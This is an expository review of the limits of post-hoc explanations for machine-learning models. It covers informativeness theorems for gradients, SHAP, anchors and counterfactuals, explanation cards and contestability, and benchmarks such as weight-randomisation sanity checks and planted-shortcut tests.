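The framework begins with what the recipient already knows. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all functions that the bank's model could be, as far as the applicant can tell. She learns her score, $f(x_0)$, which leaves only the functions that give her the same score. Then she receives an explanation, $E(f,x_0)$, which leaves only the functions that would also have produced that explanation:

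$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}.$$

If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. This happens, for example, when the bank invents an explanation without looking at the model.

Ruling out a few functions isn't enough to make an explanation useful, though. Suppose the applicant knows the model is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. A tree's output is constant between its cut-off points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the bank truthfully reports a gradient of zero. This excludes only trees with a cut-off exactly at one of her values, so the model could still do almost anything a three-level tree can do.

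To deal with such cases, Günther and colleagues measure how flexible each set of functions is by its Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

To measure the complexity of a set of functions, we draw $n$ people at random, toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function in the set whose outputs best match these labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many repetitions. If outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, a set containing a single function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches random labels only by luck, and a set that can reproduce every pattern of labels has complexity 1.

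An explanation is informative if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ has strictly lower complexity than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. Roughly, the explanation must rule out some pattern of decisions about other people that is consistent with the applicant's score.

How much an explanation reveals depends on $\mathcal F$. An applicant who knows that the model is linear can reconstruct all of it from her score and the gradient, so the complexity falls to zero. If she knows only that the bank uses some deep network, she may learn nothing from the same gradient. The bank's developer knows more, for example how deep a tree is, and so may learn something from an explanation that is uninformative to the applicant.

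### How a correct gradient can mislead

Suppose a bank can score applicants with either $f(x)=0.5x$ or $g(x)=0.5x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, where $x$ is the applicant's income above the average in units of £10,000. The two scores never differ by more than 0.01, so switching models would change few decisions. The gradient of $f$ is 0.5 everywhere, while the gradient of $g$ is $0.5+10\cos(1000x)$, which is 10.5 at $x=0$.

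An applicant on an average income who received the gradient of $g$ would expect a £1,000 raise to add 1.05 to her score. It would add about 0.045, close to the 0.05 it would add under $f$. An applicant who earned £31 more would receive a gradient of about $-9.5$, which suggests that earning less would raise his score. Both gradients are correct, but they only describe how $g$ changes over the next few pounds.

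The general proof similarly takes the function that best fits some set of random labels and bends it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until its gradient there equals the one the bank reported. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the $n$ people, so neither the fit nor the complexity changes. Günther and colleagues prove this for the set of all differentiable functions, for all polynomials, and for functions that, like $g$, stay within a small distance of a straight line. Limiting how steep a function can be does not help, because a function that is never steep can still bend sharply. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the function's steepness is limited, it is enough for the bank to report a region around the applicant in which the gradient changes slowly.

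Another possibility is to look at a wider neighbourhood. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including LIME, a common SHAP estimator, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. A least-squares line through $g$ between $x=-1$ and $x=1$ has a slope of 0.5000, the same as $f$ to four decimal places. This line is a good guide to the effect of a £1,000 raise, but a £16 raise moves the score more than 13 times as far as the line predicts. An analyst therefore needs to know what change the applicant has in mind before choosing a neighbourhood.

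### SHAP, rules and counterfactuals

SHAP has the same problem for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages the model's output over the population. In the version that most people use, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for hypothetical people who share at least one exact value with her. If income, age and debt vary continuously, a randomly drawn person has zero chance of matching her exactly on any of them. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to any sample of other people and still give her the same SHAP values. The result also holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly.

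SHAP does better when features take only a few values, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is informative about functions that are constant on a known grid of cells. On a form with two yes-or-no items, the SHAP values shared by Models A and B reduce three unknown outputs to a single unknown, $p$. The two possible applicants with only one item both score $p$, and an applicant with neither scores $-2p$. The SHAP values don't determine $p$, which is 0 in Model A and 0.25 in Model B, so they are not enough to predict which of these applicants would get a loan.

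Correlated features cause a different problem. Even if two features are equal for every real applicant, the usual version of SHAP evaluates the model on imaginary applicants for whom they differ. A developer could therefore change the SHAP values by changing the model's outputs for those imaginary applicants, without changing any real decision.

An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision, the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. If the precision is 95 per cent, the other 5 per cent can be anywhere in the region that the rule covers, and a sufficiently deep tree can arrange these exceptions to fit any finite sample of people. A rule without exceptions fixes the decision for everyone it covers. Similarly, a counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would alter the decision only if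 it is the nearest possible one.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The function's steepness and bending have limits |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | No such case among trees | The rule covers some share of the population |
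| Counterfactual from a local search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit, or the function's steepness does and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | No such case among the classes studied | Always, for these classes |

The paper first appeared as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Its current title fits the results better because anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative about functions of any complexity in the classes studied. Both describe the model across a region that contains some share of the population. The current abstract still includes the negative results and adds that the same methods become informative on suitably restricted classes.

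### When attributions are no better than guessing

Informativeness is a weak requirement, because any reduction in complexity satisfies it, however small. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) study a more practical question, whether a reader can use an attribution to infer what the model does near an input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to include functions that bend near the input, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, a reader who uses the attribution to infer the model's local behaviour may do no better than guessing.

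SHAP and integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond to it in opposite directions. Suppose the only feature, $x$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model C outputs $x$. Model D outputs $2x$ up to $x=\tfrac12$ and $2-2x$ after that. Both models average $\tfrac12$, and both output $\tfrac23$ for an applicant with $x=\tfrac23$, so her SHAP value is $\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$ in each. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 gives $\tfrac23$ in each, because both models output 0 there. Yet a small increase in $x$ would raise her score under C and lower it under D. Any rule for reading the direction from the attribution must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. With several features, linearity lets us build the same ambiguity into each one.

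If nearly all the models in use resembled C, a positive attribution would be a good sign that more of the feature helps. The theorem doesn't rule out that most models are like C, but the attribution cannot confirm it. A single query at $x=0.7$ can distinguish the two models, because Model C outputs 0.7 and Model D outputs 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and they found that querying the model repeatedly can then do better than a more complicated attribution method.

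### Do trained models behave like this?

These theorems are about sets of functions, and training may rarely or never produce the worst functions in a set. Günther and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers bend very little and are still accurate. Gradients reveal everything about linear functions and nothing about the set of all differentiable functions, but Günther and colleagues admit that their framework does not show how much a model can bend before its gradients stop being useful in practice.

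*Signal or noise?* compares networks trained to classify electrocardiograms on the same data and task but with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps correlated only moderately (0.52 ± 0.14). The correlation was similar (0.57 ± 0.13) for recognising sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, which is a simple task where only a few segments of the recording should matter. The paper points to a principle that functionally equivalent models should receive similar attributions. But two networks can be equally accurate and still respond differently to an altered heartbeat, so each map may be faithful to its own network. The result is stronger evidence against using one network's map to learn which features matter for the task in general than against the faithfulness of the maps.

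*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the informativeness theorems, gives examples that are closer to the mathematics. In a heart-disease example, it plots SHAP values for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one plot, patients of almost the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In another, the values rise with age, but increasing the patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

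Günther and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that a reader can deduce nothing tangible from a local post-hoc explanation unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They therefore find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their current form, are suitable for auditing or for the EU's AI Act. This seems right for a refused applicant who knows nothing about the model. A bank that has measured how its model behaves around her application can learn more from the explanation, and it could tell her what it found.

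### Explanation cards

The 2026 paper proposes that banks do this on an explanation card, which presents an explanation along with the conditions under which it holds. In its loan example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. In two years she will have the $14,000, but her application will differ from the counterfactual in age and income.

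Her plan depends on stability, meaning that the model must also approve people whose age and income differ somewhat from the values in the counterfactual. It also depends on monotonicity, meaning that saving $16,000 instead of $14,000 should not turn the approval back into a refusal. She may also assume that similar applicants would benefit from a similar change, which Günther and colleagues call stability around the input. The bank's letter guarantees none of this. Günther and colleagues illustrate the risk with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which changing a feature further in the recommended direction makes the counterfactual fail.

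Formally, a counterfactual is stable if each feature has a lower and an upper limit such that the model approves everyone who falls within all the limits. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because a guarantee about one applicant's rising balance covers only a single line of possible applications, and a randomly drawn person has no chance of falling exactly on it.

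The paper's sample card explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. The suggested change is for the applicant to open a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, this will work as long as the savings are above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account, regardless of housing and other credits, but a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. Unlike a bare counterfactual, these statements cover many applications, and one exception would refute them.

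A bank can read such limits off the branches of a decision tree. With a deep network, it would have to prove that the model approves everyone within the limits, and testing a sample of applications is not enough because it could miss exceptions. The sample card covers only changes to the applicant, so it would not help her if the bank retrained its model before she reapplied.

The card for SHAP addresses a mistake a doctor might make when reading a plot. Suppose the SHAP value for age is $-0.22$ for a patient of 43 and zero for a patient of 53. If the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each feature, the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. Otherwise, a change in age may also change the SHAP values of the other features, and the predicted risk can fall. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes when the ages of the patient and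 of similar patients vary, with dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to infer how the prediction would change with age.

Additivity can also hold approximately within a region. Günther and colleagues prove that if the variance of each feature's SHAP values at a given value of that feature is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, an additive model can approximate the real one with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.1. For a predicted probability, that would allow a typical error of about 0.3, so the guarantee can be weak even when each plot shows little scatter.

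Someone other than the bank would need to check these cards, since the bank has an interest in looking predictable. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors, or groups of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for inconsistencies. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. The size of the regions probably matters, because if each explanation applies to a tiny region, few people will have explanations that could contradict one another.

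Applicants would like some guarantees that no method can provide in every case. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists properties that a counterfactual method might have and proves which combinations conflict. For example, no method can always return an answer, use only new values for the features it mentions, and guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a bank lends only to people with exactly one existing credit line, and an applicant has neither a credit card nor an overdraft. Getting a card would help her unless she also got an overdraft, and vice versa. An accurate answer therefore has to include a condition, as the German card does.

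### What counterfactuals miss when someone contests a decision

The loan applicant wanted to know how to succeed next time, but someone who believes the refusal was wrong needs different information. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask whether counterfactuals give people grounds to demand that an organisation revoke a decision. They require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, not proof that the decision was wrong. For simplicity, they assume that no human took part in the decision.

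One ground for contesting a decision is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit about hiring software that used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. His case needed a particular counterfactual, that he would have got an interview with a better test score. More work experience might also have got him an interview, and an employer who could choose which counterfactual to give would have little reason to mention the test. Methods designed to give useful advice make this problem worse because they favour features that people can change, whereas discrimination claims usually concern features such as race, sex or age.

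Checking each of these features separately is not enough either. A model might still refuse an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two yes-or-no features can be changed in three combinations, and five can be changed in 31. Even if none of the 31 changes the decision, the model could still be using postcode as a proxy for race.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to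 him.

In their last case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it happened to name a ratio she already met, but not if it named her savings instead. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the data it used.

Huang and Grote propose letting people submit their own counterfactuals, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask. Behm could then have asked about the test himself. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. The counterfactual format that the CJEU suggested for credit profiles is weak on this point, because CK would benefit most if she could choose the change.

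The argument shows that a counterfactual can be true and stable but still irrelevant to the complaint. It rests on constructed cases and one well-known dispute, so it does not establish how often counterfactuals fail people in practice.

### Accurate models and how the world works

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. This can go wrong even with a linear model, where the gradient reveals everything about the function. Suppose a laboratory instrument reports $x_1=s+n$, where $s$ is the true level of some substance in a patient's blood and $n$ is random drift. Its reading on a blank sample is $x_2=n$. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly and gives the blank reading a weight of $-1$, although that reading is unrelated to the patient. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, earlier studies proved that gradients, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients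 and counterfactuals all assign importance to such variables, known as suppressors. This correctly describes the model, which does use the blank reading, but a researcher would be mistaken to take it as a clue about the patient's disease.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better models and more faithful explanations would not remove this problem. Accuracy checks compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

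The first of their three cases is a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish the left side of an image from the right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful, but recognising the markers as a shortcut required knowledge of radiology and of the data.

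In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the diagnosis in every population that researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for an X-ray might be such a feature. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make the same predictions on all available data, so collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create one by editing an image or find a ward with a fixed positioning protocol.

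In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input but could still compute its answers differently. For example, one program for Model A can multiply the two items, each 0 or 1, while another adds them and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. A faithful account of the model's internal steps would be correct about the model but could be wrong about the phenomenon. Researchers can restrict the model in advance to mechanisms they believe are real, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge of the mechanism then comes from the researchers' assumption.

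In the third case, a model would agree with the phenomenon on every input, including inputs an experimenter had deliberately altered. A faithful account of how the model's output responds to those changes would then be true of the phenomenon too, and only claims about the steps between input and output would remain open. Real models have passed tests only on limited data, so scientists usually face the first two cases. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can still suggest a hypothesis in those cases, provided that independent theory or evidence makes the hypothesis worth pursuing. To find out whether it is true, a biologist would have to intervene on the cells, because further work on the model can only improve the description of the model.

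## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Suppose a heatmap explaining a bird classifier's prediction gives most of its weight to a corner of the photograph with no bird in it. The classifier may have learned to use something in that corner, in which case its developer should fix the data and retrain, or the heatmap may be wrong and the model needs no repair. With an ordinary model, the heatmap looks the same in both cases. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that the correct heatmap for a real photograph is not well defined in advance, because a network may rely on features that no person would have chosen.

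Researchers set up tests in which they know beforehand what a correct explanation should show. They destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes, or they plant a feature that the network has to use and check whether the explanation includes it.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, began with a modest requirement. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change when someone overwrites the weights.

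"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computed a saliency map for an image, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. It then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. After each step, it measured how closely the new map resembled the original, for example by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores. Another version of the test randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

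The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the image). Guided backpropagation hardly changed. It calculates the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each unit, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, also failed.

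The maps from integrated gradients and a simpler related method, gradient times input, still showed the outline of the bird after several steps. The maps remained similar if the comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's score, but if it included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is. The map will show the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

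In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though its predictions on new images were no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps from this network differed from those of a properly trained one, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A doctor who approves of a map because it traces the anatomy may therefore be approving of the edges in the X-ray.

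### The dispute over the test

Explanation methods were soon expected to pass the test, and within a year *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the gradient-times-input method so that it passed. Other researchers questioned what passing or failing meant.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. When an image contains only a digit, an untrained network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. The saliency maps for both networks should highlight the digit, so their similarity is not evidence against the method that produced them.

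They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they chose half of the digit images at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and acorn, and one from another group such as baboon and wok. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. Once the network had been trained to about 77 per cent accuracy, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant photograph, whereas with an untrained network they highlighted both photographs. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

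Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. One of the usual similarity measures, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method adds independent noise to both maps, the variances grow and the covariance doesn't, so the maps look less alike and the method gets a better score. A method that drew its maps at random would do extremely well. Gradients of deep networks are known to be noisy, which may be part of the reason they beat guided backpropagation.

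Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Channels with large activations also tend to dominate the next layer when its weights are randomised. By their theorem, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive response is at most about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely alter the output, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

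This helps to explain why guided backpropagation did much better in a deletion test than the gradient methods that had outperformed it under randomisation. Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the model's output. Such deletion scores have their own faults, so they don't settle which ranking is right.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The gradient methods then scored worse, as Binder's argument predicts, but the widest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. The other version randomises the whole network at once and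 asks whether the map has become more disordered, measured by its entropy:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map's scores and $\xi(\hat e)$ is the entropy of the scores in the map from the random network. A method that always produced random maps would score about zero, because its maps would be equally disordered before and after the network is randomized. The repair also assumes that a faithful map of a random network should look disordered.

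Nobody in this dispute rejects the original requirement that explanations depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and the studies by Yona and Greenfeld suggest some caution about failures too. A method that fails on one task is worth testing again on a task where the trained and untrained networks should disagree.

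### Planting a shortcut

Passing the randomisation test shows that an explanation depends on the model's weights, but not that it identifies the right feature. A developer can test that with a planted shortcut. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained pairs of models in which the relative importance of some features was supposed to be known, and found that certain methods tended to assign importance to features that mattered less.

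*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) gave networks several kinds of fault. In one case, the background of each training image revealed the label. The explanation methods exposed this fault, but they could not conclusively identify training examples with wrong labels. Methods like guided backpropagation, which alter how the gradient passes through the network, did not respond to changes in the higher layers. Even when a method worked, the people in the study judged the models mostly by their predictions rather than by the explanation maps.

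The background result holds only if the networks used the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on the pictures of dogs and birds could recognise the animals with high accuracy even when the background was missing. A map that highlighted the animal might have been correct, so the test did not have a known answer.

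Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which a network could predict the labels only by using a known feature. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species, chose pairs of species that are easy to confuse, and reassigned the labels by coin toss. They then altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways, so that only the alteration predicted the label: a watermark, blurring, extra noise, or a change of brightness or hue in part of the picture. A network that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average, so a network with 95 per cent accuracy on new images must be using it.

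Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of each map's total score fell inside the altered region for these 70 networks, and expected the share to be close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods they tested (gradients, a smoothed version of gradients, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its score in altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there.

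The maps were often worse for images without the watermark. The missing watermark was good evidence that such an image was negative, but a heatmap has no obvious way to highlight something that isn't there. An explanation given to a refused applicant could have the same problem if the model refused her because a field was empty.

A test on text showed an even clearer failure. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Since the labels were otherwise random, the networks had to use the articles to reach their accuracy of over 97 per cent. Many researchers had read a network's attention weights, the numbers it uses to combine the words of a text, as a measure of each word's importance. But the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 10.3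 per cent of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. This is less surprising given that the network mixes neighbouring words together before it applies the weights, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the article in front of it.

Another kind of model selects some of the words in a review and classifies the review from those words alone. It identified the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only half of each review, it sometimes selected articles from the uninformative half. The classifier had received those words, so the explanation was true in a narrow sense, but it would have misled anyone trying to learn the rule.

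In all these experiments the researchers knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined the harder case in which the user has no shortcut in mind. It concluded that explanations often work for shortcuts that people already suspect but work poorly for unexpected ones. This makes them less useful for finding faults, because they seem to work best when the developer needs them least. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a developer who suspects a watermark can run the model on pairs of images with and without it.

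The studies also assume that the model's developer is not trying to conceal anything. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can make a biased model's explanations look harmless without removing the bias.

### When a faithful attribution misleads

The planted-feature tests assume that a feature unrelated to the label deserves no credit. Suppressor variables, like the blank reading in the earlier blood-test example, are an exception, and they make the right answer hard to determine.

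Suppose a camera sorts light parts from dark ones on a conveyor belt, under a lamp that flickers between bright and dim. Each part adds $+1$ or $-1$ to its own pixel, and the lamp adds $+1$ or $-1$ to both that pixel and the neighboring pixel of empty belt. The four combinations of part and lamp are equally common.

| Part | Lamp | Part's pixel $x_1$ | Belt's pixel $x_2$ | Model output $x_1-x_2$ |
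|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | Dim | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Dark | Bright | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dark | Dim | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The belt's pixel has no relation to the label, since half the parts are light whether that pixel is 1 or −1. But the model needs it to reach 100 per cent accuracy. The part's pixel alone determines the label only when it is 2 or −2, so without the belt's pixel the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent.

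The second row shows a light part under a dim lamp. If SHAP treats the pixels as independent, each pixel's credit is its weight times its difference from the average, which is $1\times 0=0$ for the part and $-1\times(-1)=1$ for the belt. All the credit goes to an empty piece of belt. The other version of SHAP accounts for how the pixels vary together. Knowing only that $x_1=0$ leaves the output equally likely to be 1 or −1, and so does knowing only that $x_2=-1$, while knowing both gives 1. Each pixel therefore adds 0 to the expected output if it comes first and 1 if it comes last, so the two split the credit evenly, and neither version gives the belt zero.

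As with the blank reading, both attributions describe the model accurately but can mislead a reader about the world. An engineer who mistook the belt for a shortcut and cropped it out would lower accuracy to 75 per cent.

Haufe and colleagues analysed this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, where a sensor that picks up only interference can receive a large weight. XAI-TRIS, an image benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe released in 2023, includes backgrounds that can act as suppressors and treats any importance assigned to them as an error. Popular explanation methods often did no better on it than random maps or edge detectors. Those scores are good evidence that the maps mislead people about the data, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the networks, because a network may be using the background just as the sorting model uses the belt.

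The same objection applies, to a lesser extent, to the bird experiment. A network could detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, and a faithful map would then give some credit to pixels outside the patch. This seems unlikely to account for all of the missing 31 per cent, and it would not explain why the results differed so much between methods.

### Newer benchmarks and newer methods

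Recent work has produced many more tests with known answers, and in most of them the answer comes from how the researchers generated the data. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a short, label-dependent pattern to a background signal and records the pattern's location. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Since the backgrounds do not predict the shape, it treats any credit they receive as a definite error. The belt does not predict the part either. Treating this credit as an error assumes that the network did not learn to use the backgrounds, which may be reasonable for large shapes on busy pages.

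A network can also solve the task in a way the designer did not intend. *XAI-Units* (2025) links this to the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but work differently, and argues that a right explanation derived from the data can be trusted only for a model built by hand to match it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for tabular data for defining the right explanation independently of the model.

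*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests explanation methods on synthetic datasets, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features, most of them noise, and labels determined by a formula. It trains one network per dataset, applies every explanation method to that network, and repeats this with four random seeds. The answer key comes from the formula, but the network only approximates the formula, classifying about 92 per cent of test cases correctly when it is linear and about 84 per cent when features interact. Restricting the comparison to correctly classified cases helps, but a network can get a case right for the wrong reason. For the interacting features, the key is the formula's gradient multiplied by the input, which favours methods that calculate something similar over methods such as SHAP, which measure something different.

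Researchers have mostly given newer methods the easier test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which looks for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. Its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomised every weight in the network and made new maps for 100 photographs. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, and only about 4 per cent of the pixels selected in either map appeared in both. Randomising every weight avoids the objection about untouched lower layers, but not the one about noise.

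*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. Correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30 once the first layer was random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported low similarity for HiT, an image classifier built to be interpretable. Researchers have since compared trained and random networks to test sparse autoencoders too.

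These results show that the new maps depend on the model, but not whether the maps would have found Zhou's watermark. The plain gradient had already passed the same kind of test in 2018.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five post-hoc methods on a synthetic benchmark, XAI-Bench, using several random seeds. The correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, which gives little reason to think that choosing a better method solves the problem. When features were strongly correlated, methods based on Shapley values performed worse than MAPLE. LIME deteriorated most as the number of features grew, and exact calculation became infeasible beyond ten features. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so a loan form with 30 fields would have over a billion. Lenders should expect these conditions, since credit data typically have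 many correlated features.

Such tests also work for models designed to be readable. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people judge the allocation of humanitarian aid, trains on an artificial population whose preferences the researchers chose. The model has to recover the ranking of seven criteria with a rank correlation of at least 0.85 and the correct top three. This is fairly strict, since swapping the fourth and sixth criteria would pass but swapping the fourth and seventh would not. A looser check requires the model's groups of respondents to match those built into the population with an index above 0.25, where chance gives about 0 and a perfect match gives 1. The researchers fixed every threshold before training, so they could not adjust the pass mark to the result. They also warn that passing all eight coded checks would not confirm every conclusion in their specification.

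### From planted features to learned ones

A planted feature is usually one thing in one place, with a simple link to the label. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic data and networks, concedes that its settings may look primitive compared with real ones, but defends them as a controlled laboratory. That is a good defence when the aim is to find faults in a method. If attention weights give little weight to the only informative words in a review, there is little reason to trust them with a subtler pattern.

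Success in these tests transfers less well to real networks than failure does, because real networks combine many weak features and may use each one differently depending on the others. The type of data also matters. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from weight randomisation on images did not carry over directly to text.

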